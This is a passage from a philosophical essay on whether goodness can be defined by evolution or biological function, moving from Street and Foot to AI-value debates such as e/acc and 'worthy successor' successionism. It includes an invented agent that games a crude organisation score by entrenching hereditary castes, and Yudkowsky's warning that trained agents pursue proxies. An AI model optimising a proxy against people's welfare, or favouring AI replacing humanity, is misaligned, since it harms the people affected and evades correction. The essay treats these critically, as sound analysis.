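Or realists may say that selection led us towards the truth, because ancestors who grasped what was really valuable had more children. Street treated this as a scientific hypothesis and thought it a poor one. A simpler hypothesis is that parents who felt strongly moved to feed their babies had more surviving babies. This explains why we value our children's lives, and it does so without mentioning any truth about value. Similarly, we can explain why people snatch their hands from a fire without supposing that they perceive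 that the fire deserves to be avoided. The simpler hypothesis also explains why we hold these particular beliefs, whereas the realist has to say that they happen to be the true ones.

Street concluded that we should give up realism. She holds that what is valuable for a person depends on what follows from that person's evaluative attitudes.

Street's challenge to realists also applies to someone who defines good as fitness. He is a realist in Street's sense, since an animal's fitness does not depend on what anybody values, and Street considered realists who identify values with natural facts. He can reply that if goodness is fitness, selection did lead our attitudes towards goodness, because it favoured attitudes that raised fitness. But he still needs a reason to identify goodness with fitness rather than with some other natural fact. He might appeal to our judgements about which things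 are good, but selection has influenced those judgements too, so the same question arises about them. His definition would also make our attitudes poor guides to goodness wherever we now care about things that leave us fewer descendants.

Street's conclusion does not support him either. Her premise about selection is about where people's values came from, but on her view what is good for people depends on what they value, whatever caused them to value it. Suppose a woman wants above all to finish a history of her town and has no wish for children. On Street's view, finishing the book is valuable for her even if no descendant of hers ever reads it. Fitness would become her good only if her attitudes changed.

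David Enoch, one of several realists who have answered Street, suggested in 2010 that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, selection would push us towards roughly true moral beliefs even if our ancestors never perceived any moral facts. Critics object that Enoch uses a moral belief to defend moral beliefs. He can reply that we also have to use our eyes to test our eyesight. His premise is much weaker than the evolutionary criterion because it allows many things besides survival to be good.

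The American philosopher William FitzPatrick questioned how many of our moral beliefs natural selection explains. He thought that many might come from reasoning within traditions that train people to notice bad arguments, as people do in mathematics and philosophy. Selection may explain why we favour our own children, but it is much less clear that it explains why some people came to think that strangers' children matter just as much.

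### Natural goodness in plants, animals and people

Another group of philosophers went back to Aristotle to base goodness on facts about living things without relying on evolution. They started by questioning how Moore had used the word "good". In 1956 Peter Geach pointed out that a red car is both red and a car, but a small elephant is only small *for an elephant*. Geach thought that "good" works like "small". Moore had looked for a property that good books, good deeds and good weather all share, but on Geach's view we first have to know what kind of thing we are judging.

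Michael Thompson's "The Representation of Life" (1995) explained what such knowledge is like for living things. He studied sentences that naturalists use to describe a kind, such as "The domestic cat has four legs". This sentence remains true if a cat loses a leg, so it does not mean that every cat has four. Nor do such sentences mean that most members of the kind fit the description. Naturalists can truly say that the mayfly breeds shortly before it dies, although most mayflies die too early to breed.

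These sentences also combine in a way that statistics do not. If 60 of 100 beetles are large and 60 are green, as few as 20 may be both. But if "the cat has four legs" and "the cat has two eyes" are both true, then so is "the cat has four legs and two eyes." Together, such sentences describe how a kind of creature lives, and we can judge an individual by them. A cat born with three legs lacks something that cats have, so it is defective in that respect.

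The British philosopher Philippa Foot built an account of morality on this in *Natural Goodness* (2001). She restricted the relevant statements to those about features that matter to how the kind gets food, defends itself and reproduces. An oak needs deep, sturdy roots because it is tall and heavy, so shallow roots are a defect in an oak, though they might not be in a creeping plant. She supposed that the blue patch on a blue tit's head plays no such part, so a bird without one need not be defective. But biologists have found that the patch reflects ultraviolet light and affects the choice of mates. Her example therefore shows how observation can correct these judgements.

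Behaviour can be defective too. Wolves hunt in packs, so there is something wrong with a wolf that eats its share but takes no part in the hunt. The same is true of a honeybee that finds nectar but does not perform the dance that tells other bees where it is.

Foot argued that we judge people in the same way, except that human beings act for reasons. Elizabeth Anscombe had pointed out how much human life depends on promises. A dying mother cannot force her neighbours to bring up her children, but she can get someone to promise to do it. People could hardly secure such goods if they could not rely on promises. For Foot, a man who breaks his word when keeping it becomes inconvenient therefore has something wrong with him, as the free-riding wolf does. The fault is in his will, because he sees that he has a reason to keep his word and does not act on it.

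Sorley had objected to Edith Simcox that human beings, unlike bows, are not for anybody's use. Foot could answer that an oak's roots have a function in the life of the oak, even if nobody uses the tree.

That job is the root's function in Foot's sense, which has nothing to do with fitness. She distinguished a feature's function, which is the part it plays in how members of the species live now, from an adaptation, which is a matter of the species' history. William Harvey could say in 1628 that the heart pumps blood round the body without knowing how hearts had evolved, and he would have been right even if they had not evolved at all.

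### Functions that come from past selection

Many philosophers of biology tie function to selection. On their view, the heart's function is to pump blood because ancestors whose hearts pumped well had more offspring, which is why hearts exist today. Hearts also make noise, but the noise did not help ancestors reproduce, so making it is not a function. This account explains how a heart can have a function it fails to perform. A diseased heart is still *supposed* to pump because earlier hearts were selected for pumping.

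Peter Godfrey-Smith amended the account in 1994 so that only recent selection counts. Feathers may first have spread because they kept animals warm, but on his view their function in a swallow's wing depends on why selection has recently kept them there.

William Casebeer used Godfrey-Smith's account in *Natural Ethical Facts* (2003) to defend a modern version of Aristotle's ethics. He held that moral facts are facts about functions, and that a person lives well by functioning well. He replied to Moore by following W. V. Quine, who denied any sharp line between truths of meaning and truths of fact. If Quine was right, a good theory of human functions may revise what we mean by "good", and our first impression that a question is open is weak evidence against such a theory. Casebeer's position resembles the synthetic identities of the Cornell realists, and he likewise still has to show that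 human functions and human goodness match.

### The lion and the nurse

A male lion that takes over a pride often kills the previous males' cubs. He may hold the pride for only two or three years, and a lioness who has lost her cubs is ready to mate much sooner than one who is nursing. Langur monkeys do something similar, and many biologists think selection has favoured the behaviour in both.

A definition of good as fitness has to specify whose fitness counts. When a male lion kills a lioness's cubs, he raises his own fitness and lowers hers, so the killing is good for him and bad for her, and the definition does not settle whether the act itself is good. If good meant everyone's total fitness, the killing would probably be bad, since fewer cubs survive, but biologists do not find that selection generally favours whatever has the highest total.

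On the selection account of function, killing the cubs may be what the male lion's disposition is for, in which case a male that spared them would be malfunctioning. Few people would mind this as a claim about lions. But suppose scientists discovered that men had inherited a disposition to kill their stepchildren because it had recently helped their ancestors to have children of their own. If Casebeer's theory is right, that discovery would be some reason to think that a loving stepfather was functioning badly. No such disposition has been discovered. Martin Daly and Margo Wilson found that small children are at much greater risk from step-parents than from genetic parents, but they thought the killings were a by-product of weaker parental love, not an adaptation.

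Casebeer could answer that human beings have many functions, most of which depend on living peacefully with others, and that a person functions well only when these fit together. This seems right about the stepfather, but a man might fulfill more of his functions by secretly killing a rival than by leaving him alone. To rule this out, Casebeer would need to rank the functions, and past selection provides a ranking only by how much they affected reproduction.

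Foot can treat the two cases differently. "The male lion kills the cubs of a pride he has taken over" may belong in a correct description of how lions live, so a male that does this need not be a defective lion. Lions do not act on reasons, so the judgement goes no further. Human children depend on adults for many years, and adults can understand this, so a man who kills a child is ignoring one of the strongest reasons there is. Foot would judge him the same way even if his ancestors had flourished by killing children.

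The other test case is a nurse who has no children and spends forty years looking after strangers. Her biological fitness is very low, though she might raise it a little by helping her nieces instead. The selection account handles her case no better. Sympathy probably spread because it led people to help relatives and others who would return the favour, so comforting a dying stranger with no family is not what her sympathy was selected for.

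Foot discussed choices like the nurse's. She accepted that being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, as poor eyesight is, but denied that choosing not to have them is a defective choice. Bringing up a family is one of the great human goods, she thought, but work that a person cares about may be a good reason to give it up. She could say this because she thought human good goes well beyond survival and reproduction. Nearly everyone will agree with her about the nurse, but it is less clear that Foot's reason comes from the natural history of the species, since we would not say the same of an oak that produced no acorns.

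### Can the two kinds of function be kept apart?

In *Teleology and the Norms of Nature* (2000), FitzPatrick argued that the parts and behaviour of organisms are ultimately for spreading the genes responsible for them, and that they serve an animal's welfare only when doing so helps spread those genes. Male elephant seals, for example, are enormous because large males win fights and father most of the pups. Their size is of little benefit to the seals otherwise. Most males never breed, and fighting bulls sometimes crush pups. The size is for spreading genes, not for the good of the individual or the species. In FitzPatrick's view, norms based on such functions give us no reason to do anything.

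In "Have Elephant Seals Refuted Aristotle?" (2012), Micah Lott replied that the biologists' question of why males became so large is different from the question of how elephant seals live, and that a true answer to the first does not make every answer to the second false. Foot also never said that people should do whatever serves their genes or even their species; in her account, a good person responds well to reasons.

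The reply works, but it raises another problem, which Scott Woodcock put as a dilemma in 2006. If observation settles how human beings live, raiding other groups and despising outsiders may turn out to be as typical of us as hunting is of wolves. Darwin had already collected many reports of infanticide. If Foot leaves such things out because they are bad ways for human beings to live, she is using a moral judgement to write the natural history from which moral judgements were supposed to follow.

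Some of Foot's defenders accept this and deny that it is a fault. Thompson argued that we learn about jellyfish only by watching them, but that each of us also knows what human beings are from the inside, by being one, just as we know without looking in a mirror that we are thinking. John Hacker-Wright similarly defended Foot by arguing that her idea of a life form was never part of empirical biology. This protects her account from discoveries about our ancestors, but it also means that biologists lack the special authority about human goodness that Waddington and Casebeer had hoped to establish.

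John McDowell raised a related difficulty by imagining a wolf that acquires reason. The wolf knows that wolves hunt together and that the pack needs every member. It can still wonder whether to join in or to lie in the sun and eat what the others bring back. Telling it that wolves hunt together only repeats what it already knows. Foot would answer that a wolf with reason is a new kind of creature, whose good includes acting on good reasons. But then the wolf needs to hear those reasons, such as that the others will go hungry, and they would be reasons for any creature that could understand them.

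Some philosophers of biology have developed a third account of function, which depends neither on past selection nor on a description of the organism's kind. Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno proposed in 2009 that a part has a function when it helps to maintain an organised whole that in turn maintains the part. The heart pumps blood, which keeps the body alive, and the body keeps the heart supplied. This account is close to the Victorian idea of an organic whole, and it lets biologists identify a part's function by studying the organism as it is now. Reproduction is hard to fit into the account because having young does little to maintain the parent, so the three philosophers later extended it to systems that last for more than one generation.

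Anyone who hoped to derive an ethics from this account would face Clifford's problem of the persecuting town. A secret police force that keeps a dictator in power, and depends on the dictator's pay, helps maintain the system that maintains it, and may perform that function extremely well.

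## Evolutionary definitions of value in the debate over artificial agents

Anyone who builds an artificial agent has to decide what it will aim at or treat as good. Some writers on AI want the aim to be the growth of life, intelligence or complexity, much as Spencer wanted the greatest total of life. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats the physicist Max Tegmark's story that Google co-founder Larry Page argued at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015 that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. "Natural" and "desirable" are separate claims, because someone could be sure that digital life was coming and still wish that it weren't.

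### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement for faster technological progress, above all in AI. Its founders chose the name to tease effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the movement's thinking in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon.

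Jezos and bayeslord start from thermodynamics. Living things take in free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy, and the universe, they hold, "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at this. They treat evolution as a special case, because things that copy themselves use up energy faster. In their account, intelligence helps living things find resources, and states and companies are "meta-organisms" that compete for them. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation grow larger and smarter, whether its members are biological or artificial.

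The physics gives less support than they suppose. The result they rely on, which Gavin Crooks proved in the late 1990s, compares the probability of a process with that of its reverse. An egg that falls on the floor is far more likely to break than a broken egg is to reassemble itself. This does not show that the egg was likely to fall, or that futures using more energy are generally more likely than those using less.

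They also cite a theorem of the statistician R. A. Fisher to argue for competition and against regulation. The theorem relates how fast a population's average fitness rises to how much its members differ in fitness. Suppose half of a population leave one offspring each, half leave three, and offspring take after their parents. The average is two, but three-quarters of the next generation will be of the more fertile kind, so the average will rise to 2.5. If everyone had left two, the average would have stayed at two. Variety therefore speeds up selection, but selection favors whatever spreads, and a gambling app that hooks its customers may spread faster than a good library.

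The tenets of effective accelerationism (e/acc) do not define "good". In a conversation transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), one participant included the question of why progress is "a net emergent good" when describing the movement's core principles. Nobody would need to ask this if being good were the same as advancing civilisation, so e/acc is better read as making a criterion claim. A sympathiser agrees in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* that "we should align with the will of the universe", which is advice about what to do rather than a definition of "good".

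The advice still needs a reason. A commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but refuses because the universe wills that her body should feed younger living things. A critic in *What are some good critiques of e/acc* accuses the movement of the naturalistic fallacy and complains that its supporters reply only that anyone who fights the universe will lose. That reply is about what people can achieve, but the critic had asked what is good. It also doesn't justify the movement's aim of speeding things up, because if the outcome is certain and only its date is in doubt, supporters still have to explain why sooner is better.

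Jezos may have a better reason. According to a comment on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, he has said that a world with less consciousness would be worth less. If so, he values growth as a means to consciousness, as Spencer valued more evolved conduct as a means to pleasure. His case then depends on whether growth brings more consciousness. He and bayeslord expect it to because they think "zombie" intelligences, which feel nothing, will lose out to conscious ones, but they offer no evidence for this.

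### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, thinks the purpose of building artificial general intelligence should be to create a "worthy successor" to humanity (TechTarget, *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*). In his essay on the subject, he describes a successor that surpasses all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and moral value. He interviews researchers about the idea on his podcast, and the notes to one episode, The Trajectory's *Richard Ngo*, refer to posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

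The words "worthy" and "deserve" matter because a machine that wiped out humanity and then ran factories for ever would have succeeded us, but Faggella could still deny that it was worthy. Its worthiness would have been harder to deny by Clifford's 1875 standard, which was success in the struggle for existence.

Faggella's account of what makes a successor worthy involves "potentia", a word he takes from Spinoza for the powers by which things keep themselves in existence. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, defines it more loosely as "the spark of life" and says that Faggella thinks we have a moral duty to produce a superior species and then step aside. In his essay's list of the successor's qualities, Faggella puts "subsequently" before "moral value", as though the value came from the powers. That would make power what C. D. Broad called a good-making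 characteristic, so this is a criterion claim. One can test it by asking whether a mind that could survive anything but was always in agony would have moral value.

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on an invitation-only symposium about the worthy successor, where the former congressman Brad Carson protested that AI could simply be a tool for human flourishing. Vox calls people who would hand the world over to AI "successionists". Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that this label hides a larger group, who also want posthumans to replace our species but want them to be transformed versions of ourselves. A standard of growth cannot settle the disagreement between these groups. By that standard, two civilisations of equal size and intelligence are equally good even if only one descends from human minds, so anyone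 who prefers that one values something besides growth.

A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* argues that successionism is hard to rule out altogether, because anyone who says what makes things valuable has to accept that another being might have more of it. This is a fair point against people who think humans matter only for their intelligence. But a father who learns that the boy next door is cleverer than his son has no reason to want to swap them. People may also have a claim not to be pushed aside, however valuable their replacements would be.

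### Yudkowsky on what selection produced

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, drew the opposite lesson from evolution. In two essays from November 2007, "Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers" and "Thou Art Godshatter", he pointed out that natural selection favours only the spread of genes, yet it has produced no creature that cares about spreading them.

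Our ancestors could not work out how many descendants an action would bring. Selection instead gave them separate desires for things such as sweet food, sex and the company of friends, and in their environment people who acted on these desires usually left more descendants. The desires remained after the environment changed, and people now use contraception and drink sodas with calorie-free sweeteners. A woman who learns why evolution gave her a sweet tooth may find the explanation interesting, but she doesn't start wanting to maximise her fitness.

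Yudkowsky accepts that human values came from evolution, but uses this to argue against deriving a single aim from it. People value a jumble of things, and fitness is hardly ever among them. He also warns engineers that an agent rewarded for high scores may end up pursuing things that merely accompanied those scores during training. Even if someone chose organic advancement as the target, the resulting agent might not pursue it.

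The AI researcher Quintin Pope disputed the warning in 2023. Evolution selects genomes, which only indirectly shape what a brain learns, whereas engineers adjust the learning system itself. Pope thought a person's learning within one lifetime was a closer parallel to training. If he is right, our indifference to fitness is weak evidence of how far a trained agent will stray from its target.

The ethical half of Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on that comparison. It doesn't prove that fitness isn't good, since everyone might be mistaken about what is worth having. But anyone who defends fitness this way can no longer appeal to what people want, and needs another reason to think that fitness matters.

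### Learning values from what people do

Designers might hope to avoid choosing an aim by having the machine learn its values from people. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, call this "mimetic" alignment, because the machine imitates what people do, say or prefer. In "anchored" alignment, designers tie the machine's behaviour to something valuable in itself. For example, a mimetic machine might be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one might be built always to be honest. They cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn conversation from other users, as a warning about mimetic alignment. Users sent Tay racist and misogynistic messages, it began to send similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down.

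Kim and colleagues argue that mimetic alignment commits the naturalistic fallacy. They credit the term to Moore but use it for Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Designers could make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values, but Kim and colleagues think this premise is false, because most people cheat a little and nobody wants to share all the values they observe in others. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), they applied the same reasoning to the suggestion that a machine might learn ethics through simulated evolution, since a norm can evolve without being valid.

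Tay was imitating, not inferring, so the fallacy belongs to designers who conclude that whatever their machine has picked up must be right. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson accept in *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021) that learning from behaviour need not involve the fallacy if independent ethical principles support what the machine learns. They describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. Its designers had let it learn from people who behaved well, and on a crowded New York pavement it might have learned to jostle people instead.

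Kim and colleagues also see a role for observation. One of their principles is that an agent's reasons for acting must still hold up if everyone with the same reasons acted likewise. An ambulance driver who wants to use the siren on every trip, emergency or not, fails this test if other motorists would ignore sirens once every ambulance driver did the same. The "ought" comes from the principle, and a survey of motorists can show whether the plan passes. They also accept that what people generally prefer probably does them more good, though the inference is "hardly foolproof".

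A critic can go further and say that people's moral judgements are evidence about what is right, even though they don't define it, just as astronomers' reports are evidence about a comet. Kim and colleagues are wary of this evidence because experiments have found that even professional ethicists' intuitions shift with irrelevant details. That is a reason to check moral judgements against one another, but it would be hard to do without them. If a principle passed every test of logic but permitted torture for fun, most people would rely on a moral judgement to reject it.

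### An invented example: the society of castes

Suppose engineers tell an agent to plan a society and give it a score to maximise. The score is the number of occupations multiplied by their interdependence, measured as the share of other occupations that would soon stop if one did. This is a crude version of differentiation and integration.

The agent compares two plans. Lattice has 400 hereditary castes, each trained from birth for one task, and a dependence of 0.9, so it scores 360. Orchard has 40 occupations and a dependence of 0.3, so it scores 12. The agent chooses Lattice, although people there enjoy 30 days in every hundred and people in Orchard enjoy 80.

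It would also have a reason to keep the castes rigid. If weavers could learn to bake, a bakers' strike would no longer stop everything else, and the dependence figure would fall. The evolutionary standards of the 1880s also disagreed about imaginary societies, but their authors used them only to judge societies. An agent that acts on a standard will look for whatever scores highest, including societies that the authors never thought of.

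The engineers might try to fix the score by adding seven points for each enjoyable day in a hundred. Orchard then gets 12 + 560 = 572 and Lattice gets 360 + 210 = 570, so the agent chooses Orchard. But if the agent adds three more castes to Lattice and keeps everything else the same, Lattice scores 572.7 and the agent chooses it again. Enjoyment can never add more than 700 points, but a growing population can always supply more castes. Using all six of Clifford's marks would help a little, since he counted sympathy as part of being social, but the engineers would still have to decide how many castes a given amount of sympathy should equal.

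This objection is that evolutionary aims can give wrong verdicts about what is good, and it also applies to other aims. An agent told to maximise enjoyable days, for example, might keep everyone drugged. Whatever the aim, someone has to judge whether the actions that would achieve it are good.

Moore's open-question argument is about whether being good is the same thing as having a high score, and it does not forbid anyone to choose a target. An engineer who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees isn't defining comfort, and will turn it down if people complain of the heat. Engineers who treated the organisation score the same way could see that the people of Lattice were miserable and change the score. If they believed that "better" *meant* "more organised", they would have no such reason to change it, because by their definition Lattice would be the better society. Accepting the definition can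 therefore stop people from correcting a bad target, even though it doesn't dictate which target to choose.

### What developers have written

Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, setting out how it wants Claude to think and behave. In it, the company says that by words like "good" and "ethical" it means whatever those words ordinarily mean, and it leaves open what that turns out to be. Ordinary moral talk might refer to an objective truth, a natural kind or something that human beings could broadly agree on, and it might also be confused or vary between cultures. A Cornell realist could accept all this, as could Moore or someone who believes that goodness will turn out to be organic advancement, but nothing in the constitution justifies Claude in assuming that last view. Anthropic says it left the question open to avoid making irreversible bets.

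OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None of them is a measure of growth or complexity. Faithfulness is the foundation, and OpenAI wants its models to serve what people value, within firm boundaries that the company sets and under human oversight. It treats a person's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what that person values. Because instructions can misrepresent those values, this is close to the view that observation gives evidence of value without defining it. Kim and colleagues would still ask whether what people value is good, and a model that only followed instructions would have no basis for refusing a user who asked for help in hurting someone. OpenAI relies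 on the boundaries and the other four values to handle such requests.
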